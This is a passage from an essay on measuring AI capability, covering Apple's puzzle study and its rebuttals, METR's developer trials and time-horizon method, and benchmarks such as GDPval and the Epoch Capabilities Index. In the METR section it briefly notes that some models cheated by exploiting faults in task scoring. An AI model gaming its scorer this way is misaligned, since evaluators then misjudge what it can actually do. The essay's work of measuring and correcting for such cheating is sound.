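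Raji and colleagues' main examples are ImageNet and GLUE, a collection of English-language tasks that its makers presented as a test of general language understanding. One of ImageNet's creators said it was an attempt "to map the entire world of objects". Raji and colleagues argue that the makers of a test of general ability would choose its tasks systematically or from a theory of that ability, but the makers of these tests mostly used what was easy to collect. The tests that DARPA sponsored in the 1980s had a narrower purpose. A speech-recognition programme needed a system that could transcribe speech, so one could ask directly whether the test recordings resembled the speech it would have to transcribe.

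They also cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who complained that researchers had spent years improving programs that classify irises and mushrooms in two popular datasets, with no apparent effect on botany or the study of fungi.

The argument of Raji and colleagues is strongest as a point about undefined populations, since every measurement uses a sample and a finite test of a well-defined task can be perfectly good. They don't deny that benchmarks are useful. A pollster can estimate the opinions of a whole country from a thousand people because the population is definite and the pollster can draw from it at random. Nobody has a list of everything that counts as understanding language, so nobody can draw a random sample from it.

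Their argument also doesn't show that AI systems lack general ability. Someone who has watched one model write programs, translate letters and prove theorems has some reason to think it is versatile. But that evidence comes from many unrelated tasks, and its strength depends on how much they differ from each other and from the work in question.

### Apple's puzzles

Tests that seem to prove a weakness can have poor construct validity too. The best-known example began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. They used four puzzles that could be made larger step by step, to avoid leaked questions and control the difficulty.

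The most famous puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. In Checker Jumping, two rows of n checkers have to change places, which takes (n + 1)^2 − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another agent unless their own agent is there. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

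Shojaee and colleagues ran each model 25 times on every size of puzzle and had a program check each move. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium size. Beyond a certain size, both kinds failed almost every time. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. As they approached that point, they began to write shorter reasoning, although they were well short of their length limit. Giving them the correct procedure in the prompt made no real difference.

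The paper concluded that these models do not develop general problem-solving abilities, and some readers went further. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* in Communications of the ACM, took it as new evidence that language models can't reason reliably beyond their training data. He conceded that many people also fail at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks.

The quickest reply came within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Anthropic's model Claude Opus largely wrote, made three objections:

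- The models had run up against limits on the length of their answers, or chose to stop early. In one rerun, a model wrote that it would leave out the remaining moves to avoid a long answer.
- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, yet the Apple researchers had tested such cases and counted them as failures.
- When Lawsen asked the models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one.

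The second objection was clearly right. The third was based on only a few trials, but it is plausible because textbook solutions are common.

The first objection, about length, can account for the models' failures at 13 disks and above, but not for those at eight. Models read and write in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and one move takes about ten tokens. The Apple researchers allowed 64,000 tokens, enough for 12 disks (4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens) but not for 13. Eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens. An early version of Lawsen's reply put the limit at about seven disks because it assumed that the models wrote out the whole list of moves again at every step. Lawsen corrected this, and then argued that models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have.

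Shojaee and colleagues responded by revising their paper. They removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but kept their conclusion. They reported that with eight disks, the first wrong move usually came after about 40 of the 255 moves, long before any limit. Most models also failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. To test whether unlucky word choices caused the failures, they removed the randomness from how one model, DeepSeek's R1, chose its words. R1 then failed every attempt at eight disks, compared with solving 18% when its choices were random.

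The software engineer Sean Goedecke disliked the paper, even though he doubts that language models are on the way to superintelligence. He questioned what artificial puzzles can show about these models.

### What reruns and later models showed

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both explanations on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long answers, they asked for only a few moves at a time and restarted the model from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length of the answer was not the whole problem. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making progress.

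The results for River Crossing were very different. Among cases that have a solution, the model solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. Shojaee and colleagues had noted that a boat for four changes the nature of the puzzle, and it evidently makes the puzzle much easier. The original study had measured difficulty by the number of people to move, which was a poor guide to how well the model did.

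A sudden collapse looks like a sign that the model has no real grasp of the method. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a duller explanation. Transformers work out how much attention to pay to each earlier token, and they do this slightly imprecisely. In a long task made of many similar tokens, the small errors add up until one of them pushes the model to a wrong token. From this idea they derive a formula for accuracy with two adjustable numbers: r, the rate of noise, and q, the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. For q = 2 the formula reduces to

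accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the task. Suppose r is 1/10,000. Accuracy is then 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100, 22% at length 200 and 6% at length 400. In the Tower of Hanoi each extra disk doubles the length, so three more disks would take a model from near-certain success to near-certain failure, though nothing about the way it works has changed.

They tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a long list. It generally fitted the results of three models well, though it deviated in some cases and failed completely in one. (Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which made two of the three models.) A good fit doesn't prove that errors in attention cause accuracy to fall steeply, but it weakens the argument that such a fall shows a model can't reason.

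If small errors are the problem, dividing the task and checking each piece should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) tested this on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. To have a better than even chance of finishing without a mistake, a system must average fewer than about one error in 1.5 million moves. For each move, several separate calls to the model saw only the current position and voted on what to do. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

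Voting works only if the errors are scattered. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that this is true of the Tower of Hanoi but not of Checker Jumping. In Checker Jumping, the models got most moves right almost every time but a few moves wrong more than half the time, so a majority vote chose the wrong move. Different models made these errors at different positions. Pushkin and Abbé's remedy is to have the model plan eight moves ahead from both the current and the previous position whenever the votes disagree, and then to compare the plans. With 17 checkers on each side, the puzzle takes 323 moves. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 never solved it with single moves and voting, but succeeded in 80% of runs with this method. The two authors' affiliations include Apple. Their work supports part of the original finding, that carrying out a known procedure is a real weakness of these models, separate from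 finding the procedure.

Newer models can handle harder puzzles, but they still fail as difficulty increases. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of all cases and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%, but average success still fell steeply at the harder levels. This study is weaker evidence than the others. Four of the six models failed even the easiest Sudoku, possibly in part because any formatting error counted as a failure. The researchers also assume that a model that really reasons would get worse only gradually, but Raju and Netrapalli's formula shows why that isn't necessarily true.

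The Apple study therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in its title: the reasoning models of early 2025, working without tools, could not reliably write out a few hundred moves that each depended on the last. This limit matters less in jobs where an AI can use tools. An agent with a command line can write and run a short program for the Tower of Hanoi, and a mathematician's AI can use the Lean kernel to reject every faulty step. Shojaee and colleagues had a legitimate reason to exclude such tools, since they wanted to test reasoning itself, but a forecast about work has to include them.

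### Developers who thought they were faster

The most direct way to find out whether AI helps with a job is to compare people's work with and without it. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 programmers who regularly contributed to open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

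Each developer listed tasks that their project needed, such as bug fixes, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour and recorded their screens.

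The developers took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI. Before starting, they had expected AI to shorten their work by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened it by 20%. Outside experts had also predicted that AI would save time, with economists forecasting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Earlier experiments had found large gains from AI. In one, AI cut the time for a programming task by 56%, but the task was to write a basic web server, a standard exercise with many examples online. Other studies counted lines of code or completed changes, and AI can raise those numbers by making code longer or splitting the work into smaller pieces. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by defining the tasks before randomly choosing which ones allowed AI.

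METR studied only 16 developers, and its margin of error ran from a 2% slowdown to a 39% slowdown. The developers reported their own working times, and more than half had never used Cursor. They also knew their projects extremely well, which left the AI less to contribute. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this setting. They stressed that the result does not show that AI is useless in other work or that later models would fail to help the same people. The study also found that developers can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. That finding should still hold for newer models, and it makes surveys in which developers report saving time weak evidence.

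METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, and described its problems in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers from the first trial now worked about 18% faster with AI, with a margin of error from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits worked 4% faster, and that margin also included zero. METR trusted neither number, partly because some developers had refused to take part rather than work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and these were presumably the tasks on which AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have changed who applied. Some developers now ran several agents at once, which made it unclear how much time they spent on each task.

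METR concluded that the true gain was probably larger than its data showed. The refusals are also informative, although the first trial gives reason not to rely on developers' enthusiasm alone.

### Code that passes its tests

A change to a software project has to satisfy the project's maintainers as well as pass automatic tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes written by AI agents as they would review any other contribution. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Maintainers are strict with people too, so METR corrected for this by having them review the fixes that the projects had actually adopted.

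A change can pass the tests and still be unacceptable because it breaks something they don't cover or is hard to maintain. Human contributors normally get comments and a chance to fix such faults. The agents got neither, so the study doesn't show that they couldn't have produced acceptable code. The study also covered only agents from between mid-2024 and late 2025. Still, anyone who read a score of 60% as the share of a programmer's tasks that an agent could complete unaided would have greatly overestimated that share.

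Other faults in SWE-bench Verified made agents look worse than they were, because some tests rejected correct solutions. The two kinds of error don't usefully cancel out, because they affect different tasks.

### Tests made from paid work

Researchers have also built benchmarks from paid work. In October 2025 the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published the *Remote Labor Index*. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients, in fields such as architecture, game development, animation and data analysis. The projects took freelancers an average of 29 hours each. Each AI agent received the client's instructions and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the result in place of the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

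OpenAI had published a much more favourable result a few weeks earlier. Its benchmark GDPval contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises how other professionals compared the results without knowing who had made them, and judged the best model's work at least as good as the expert's in just under half of the tasks.

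Both tests use realistic work and human judges, but their results differ by a factor of almost twenty. GDPval's tasks are shorter and come with complete instructions, whereas the freelance projects often require many files that must fit together, including drawings, sound and video. A freelance project also fails if one essential part is missing. Neither figure is the share of all work that AI could do in 2025, because neither set of tasks is a random sample of what people do at work. Raji and colleagues identified this problem, and using only real tasks does not solve it.

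The levels are also out of date. Margondai and colleagues consider the trend in GDPval its more important finding, since performance roughly tripled between the 2024 and 2025 models. But even the newest models fell short in Hong's trial of real tasks at Epoch AI.

### How often an agent succeeds

An average score also doesn't show how predictable a system is. Suppose two agents both score 70%. One solves the same 70 tasks out of 100 every time, while the other has a 70% chance of solving any given task. A company can learn which jobs to give the first agent, but it has to check everything the second one does. If a job consists of eight tasks that the first agent can solve, the first agent will always finish it, but the second will finish it only about 6% of the time (0.7^8 ≈ 0.06).

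In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues examined whether an agent gives the same result when it repeats a task, copes with small changes in wording or in its tools, can tell when it is likely to be wrong, and avoids serious damage when it fails. They tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved much less than average accuracy. Two benchmarks are a narrow base for this finding, and models released later in 2026 may do better.

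On longer jobs, errors have more time to affect the result. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison on AI research tasks in which agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but humans scored twice as high when both had 32 hours. In Vending-Bench, a simulation of a small vending business, every model that its makers tested in 2025, including those that did well on average, had some runs in which it lost track of what it was doing and never recovered. These failures had no clear connection with how much text the model could process at once.

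The puzzle studies help explain why reliability can lag behind. Repetition and voting remove random errors, as in the Tower of Hanoi, but not mistakes that a model makes every time, as in Checker Jumping. Tests and proof checkers catch many such mistakes in programming and mathematics, but a manager who asks an agent to negotiate with a supplier has no equivalent.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor made this gap part of a larger argument in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity and the internet, which changed societies profoundly but over decades. They argue that inventing new methods, developing useful products and adopting those products each happen at their own speed. A laboratory can release a better model every few months. Turning it into a product that works nearly every time takes longer, and organisations need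 longer still to change how they work. Factory owners in the early twentieth century gained little from electric motors until they had rebuilt their factories around them, which took about forty years.

Their earlier post, *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, traced AI researchers' optimism partly to the products they knew best. A wrong film recommendation or advertisement does little harm, so developers got used to calling a problem solved once the benchmark score was good. In medicine or driving, one failure can be catastrophic, and a product may need five or ten years after a successful prototype. The essay adds that regulators deliberately slow adoption where mistakes are dangerous.

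One reply is that people have taken up AI unusually fast. Margondai and colleagues cite a survey in which 39.4% of American adults under 65 reported using generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, almost double the share that used personal computers three years after those appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out that people can use a chatbot by opening a web page, whereas early personal computers were expensive, and that most users spent little time with AI. By one estimate from 2024, AI assisted with 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

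A more serious objection is that a sufficiently capable AI would not need the slow reorganisation that electricity required. Factories had to be rebuilt around the electric motor, but an AI that could learn a job from the same instructions and colleagues as a new employee could take that job without anyone rebuilding the office. The real disagreement is about whether this will happen soon. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed on this with the *AI 2027* team, which had published a scenario of very rapid progress, in a joint article of November 2025. Both sides accepted that AI would be a normal technology until it became that capable, and that it would not be normal if it did so soon.

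AI companies could also be an exception. They build the models, employ the people who use them and can change their procedures in a week. If AI speeds up AI research, capabilities can grow quickly even while hospitals and law firms hardly change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the remaining human steps and the cost of experiments to limit that growth.

By late 2026 their expectations had held up better in the wider economy than in software and AI research. At the end of 2025, 21% of American workers said that they did at least some of their work with AI, a gradual rise from 16% a year earlier. In July 2026 Margondai and colleagues found clear evidence in experiments of a shift from doing tasks to checking AI's work, but barely any in labour-market data. Robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks. Programmers adopted AI so much faster that METR had trouble finding people willing to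 work without it. METR also estimated a doubled pace of progress for October 2026, probably due mostly to AI's own contribution, as one would expect if the companies are an exception. This does not settle the matter, because slow adoption elsewhere is compatible with either view until an AI exists that can do most jobs unaided.

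## Measuring how fast AI systems improve

How soon an AI could do most jobs unaided depends largely on how fast AI systems are improving. To measure that, researchers need a scale that fits both the weak models of 2020 and the strong ones of 2026, which a single benchmark doesn't provide.

### Why one benchmark can't show a rate

A benchmark is useful for comparing models only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although the second was much better. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would probably both score almost perfectly on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Scores on any one test therefore tend to follow an S-shaped curve over the years. Progress looks slow at first, then very fast, and then seems to stop, even if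 the models improve steadily.

A benchmark's percentage scale is arbitrary because it depends on which questions its makers included. Adding easy questions raises the scores of weak models and makes later progress look smaller. A ten-point rise also represents a different gain depending on the starting score. A rise from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of the errors, but a rise from 89% to 99% removes more than nine tenths. Scores on one test therefore can't show whether progress is speeding up.

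### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

An earlier dispute concerned the choice of scale. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, collected tasks on which language models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then did much better. They called these abilities "emergent" and argued that nobody could have predicted them from smaller models' results. This was alarming for security because a dangerous ability might appear just as suddenly.

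Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the jump often comes from the scoring rule. Suppose the answer to a sum has ten digits, and the model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, its score is p¹⁰:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Share of sums fully right |
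| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Under exact-match scoring, which gives credit only when the whole answer is right, a model whose accuracy per digit rises steadily from 50% to 80% can seem to barely improve before its score rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of wrong characters, performance improved smoothly with model size. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, one of which was exact match. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced sudden jumps in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

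A harsh rule is sometimes the right one, though. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program that almost breaks into a computer has not broken in. So a model can become useful or dangerous quite suddenly while its underlying ability grows gradually. What the reply of 2023 offers is a way to see the change coming, by tracking the chance of getting each step right. (Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues later found another cause. The sudden jumps faded as they gave the models practice at the kind of test in question.)

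### How METR measures a time horizon

METR expresses AI ability in human working time instead of percentages. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The current version of the test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security.

METR first hires professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that each task typically gets about four attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so one hour and four hours give two hours. For 29% of the tasks, it had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead.

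METR then connects the AI model to software that lets it use tools, and runs it six times on each of the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that reviewers also look for runs in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring, and correct the results.

Finally, METR fits a curve for each AI:

log-odds of success = α − β·log₂(t).

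Here t is the number of minutes the task takes a human. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so their logarithm is zero when success and failure are equally likely. α is higher for a more capable AI, and β measures how quickly its success declines as tasks get longer. Setting the log-odds to zero gives log₂(t) = α/β, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β).

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes. In *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) noted at the time that its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. These two numbers imply that α was about 4.01 and β about 0.565, so the odds of success fall by about 43% each time the task length doubles. The curve gives GPT-5 a 94% chance of success on a five-minute task and a 26% chance on an eight-hour task.

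People often misread these numbers. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not the AI, which is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes. It also doesn't mean that the AI can replace an experienced employee for two hours, because the people METR times have never seen the project before, so their times resemble those of a new hire or a freelancer. The tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most office work lacks.

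Even among tasks near a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success varies widely from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a calculation by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

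### What depends on the doubling time

METR's original chart, from March 2025, showed horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. A doubling time of 7 months gives a factor of 3.3, and one of 3.6 months gives a factor of 10. Over two years, a five-hour horizon would grow to about 54 hours at the slower rate, a little over a working week, and to about 500 hours at the faster rate, or three months of full-time work.

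The same data show both a slower and a faster rate, depending on the starting year. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time is 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, equivalent to yearly growth factors of 3.6, 7 and 17. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the new figures, summarises them as growth of about 3 times a year before 2024 and about 10 times a year since.

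The choice of tasks also affects the measured speed of progress. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with METR's earlier set of 170 tasks and 131 days with the new set. The new tasks explain only part of this difference. Chance and, to a small extent, new testing software also changed the estimates, and the two trends cover slightly different sets of models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the line between them became steeper. The new tasks were ones that had since passed METR's quality checks, not ones chosen to make progress look faster, and they probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. The margin of error for the new figure is 107 to 161 days, so the yearly factor could be anywhere from about 5 to 11.

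The past data also can't show which way the curve will bend. METR found that exponential growth fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would approach infinity at a fixed date. But *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four plausible curves to the newer data and found that they matched it about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

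### Whether human time is a good measure of difficulty

METR's method treats each task's human time as exact, although it may come from a few attempts or a guess. To see how much this matters, ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data in November in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026). The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. If METR's human times are too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from each other, every horizon is off by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

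The doubling time is more stable because it depends only on ratios. If every recorded human time were twice the true time, every horizon would also be twice as long, and the growth from one model to the next would look the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler mentions that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people, which could not be tested without more data from METR. If so, an average professional would have taken longer on those tasks than the recorded times, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows.

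Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians, examined whether tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. In METR's formula, difficulty rises by the same amount each time t, the time a task takes people, doubles. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂(t) with a flexible curve that can rise quickly, slowly or not at all, but is the same for every AI. When they fitted the new formula to part of the data, it predicted the rest better than the original did.

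The new curve is close to a straight line for most task lengths, as METR assumed, but it is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. This means a half-hour task in METR's collection is barely harder for an AI than a task of a few minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

This could make part of the recent acceleration an illusion. On the new tasks, METR put the horizon at about 5 minutes for GPT-4o (May 2024) and about an hour for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). Most of that rise falls in the flat stretch. But the flat stretch can't explain the next rise, which was entirely above the half-hour mark. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later, a doubling time of about 3.7 months. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. They note that the calculation doesn't use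 release dates, so the method does not produce the trend by itself.

### What the curve can't show about long tasks

The philosopher Toby Ord has concluded from the shape of the data that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on. He had first suggested, in 2025, that the risk might be constant for every minute the task would take a human, which would give the agent a half-life, like a radioactive substance. At a constant risk, an agent with a half-life of 137 minutes would have only a 9% chance of completing an eight-hour task, compared with 26% on METR's curve for GPT-5.

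Zhao shows that the data can't support this conclusion. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and the long tasks that agents complete may be the easier ones. The overall risk could then appear to fall even if the risk within every task were constant or rising. METR never observes the same task at two lengths, so its data can't distinguish a real fall from an apparent one.

Zhao gave two reasoning models a task whose steps a program could check one by one. The task had a short version and a long version with twice as many steps, and both started with the same steps. In all four experiments, the models made more mistakes on these shared steps in the long version. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists that the models had to read in that version. A step that an agent handles well in isolation may therefore become harder as part of a bigger job, and success on short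 tasks may be a poor guide to success on long ones.

### The top of the range

METR has few tasks long enough to test the most capable AI systems. Of its 228 tasks, only 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those. METR estimates the task length at which an AI's success rate falls to 50%. When an AI solves most of the longest tasks, that length lies near or beyond the end of the data, and a few tasks with guessed times determine the estimate. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

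Small technical choices also matter more for estimates of recent models. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that correcting a fitting mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones.

METR (2026) explained in a note on the method's limitations that an AI's 80% horizon can get shorter when the AI gets better at very long tasks. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit the easy and hard tasks separately. Better results on long tasks flatten the whole curve, which may then predict more failures on short tasks, whether or not they occur. A 99% horizon would be even less reliable, because METR would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could change the result.

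### The update of November 2026

METR responded to these limits with an update that Kinniment and colleagues published on November 20. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, they added more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models remained weaker at work that requires judgment than at programming.

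In one of the new tasks, models designed tests of AI ability, which is METR's own line of work. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Such tasks matter because research depends on similar judgments, such as which question to pursue next. Companies train models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. It is much harder to reward a model for choosing a good research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the direction was good.

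Judgment is also improving, however. A year earlier, METR rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing tests. It now rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", though that bar must be lower than being useful to METR. Two ratings on such a coarse scale aren't enough to calculate a rate of progress, and Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects that trends on such work will remain difficult to establish. It is therefore unclear whether judgment lags behind programming by a fixed number of months, which would only delay the effects of AI, or is falling further behind.

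METR had earlier found similar exponential trends outside software, though with very different time horizons. One critic replied in *Transformer* that these trends support the software result less than they seem to. The critic argued that, as in software, many of the human completion times are guesses, the tasks are unrealistic, and AI companies train their models heavily for them, so the same errors could produce the same trend everywhere.

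### Horizons on real work

Companies can estimate time horizons from the tasks their own employees give to AI, and OpenAI and Google published such estimates in the autumn of 2026. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared them with the predictions of METR's trend. Naam extrapolated that the best models should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work inside the company (roughly 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (roughly 9 minutes). When Naam compared the same models instead of the best ones available, the predictions were still 33 and 41 times too high.

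The difference is partly arithmetic. Some of employees' requests may be impossible, or too vague for anyone to carry out, an objection that Naam discusses. If 15% of requests are like that, an AI must succeed on 94% of the others to succeed on 80% of all requests. For GPT-5, with the curve given above, this would cut the horizon from 25 minutes to less than 5. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, even a perfect AI would have no 80% horizon. METR, by contrast, tries to remove faulty tasks from its collection.

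Impossible requests are a weaker explanation for Naam's other finding, that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implies. A constant share of impossible requests would lower the horizon but not slow its growth, as long as the curve for the other requests kept its shape. Four months at one company is a short record, though, and employees may give harder work to better models. Naam's prediction is also an extrapolation from another index, not a measurement by METR. Even so, predictions of what an AI will reliably do in an office next year will probably be far too optimistic if they are based on METR's hours.

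### One scale for many benchmarks

That other index is the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method behind it, by Ho and colleagues, deals with saturation by joining many benchmarks together. Each model m gets an ability C and each benchmark b gets a difficulty D and a slope a, and the model's expected score is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is large if the benchmark's questions are about equally hard, since a small gain in ability then takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them. Ho and colleagues fitted the abilities, difficulties and slopes to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared without having taken the same test if enough other models link their tests. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so the researchers set WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at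 1.

On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65. Raw percentages are a misleading measure of this improvement because they also depend on the benchmark's difficulty. According to the formula, the score should rise from 83% to 93% on WinoGrande, and from 26% to 50% on a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 2.65. The gain in points is more than twice as large on the harder benchmark, even though the models are the same.

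The best models gained 0.55 units a year (margin of error 0.45 to 0.67). Like METR, Ho and colleagues did not use release dates in the fit, and the ability of the best models still rose in roughly a straight line. Their scale also agrees well with METR's. They could predict a model's time horizon in minutes from its ability C as e^(3.69C − 4.58), with a squared correlation of 0.85. For GPT-5 this gives 181 minutes, between METR's old estimate of 137 and its newer one of 214. A year's gain of 0.55 units corresponds to a horizon 7.6 times as long, or a doubling about every four months.

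This agreement makes it less likely that METR's trend is peculiar to its tasks. But the evidence is not fully independent, because the benchmarks, like METR's tasks, consist mostly of questions that a program can mark. A single number also hides differences between models. Claude models do better than their overall ability predicts on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses pictures, while Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues also think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which almost all scores were still near zero. FrontierMath's Tier 4 was among the hardest in their list in late 2025, and GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved it by September 2026.

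The index also provides some evidence of acceleration. *METR Time Horizons* finds that the index began rising faster after 2024, much as the time horizons did. Epoch AI, which maintains the index, found acceleration in three measures of progress but not in a fourth, WeirdML V2, which tests models on machine-learning problems without outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the first reasoning models, too little data to detect a change reliably. It also cautions that the three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics. Companies have worked hardest on these subjects, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

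### Forecasts and what happened

Several people who expected very fast progress in 2025 were wrong. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August, but GPT-5 came out with a horizon of a little over two. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, but not dramatically faster. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 over the longer term.

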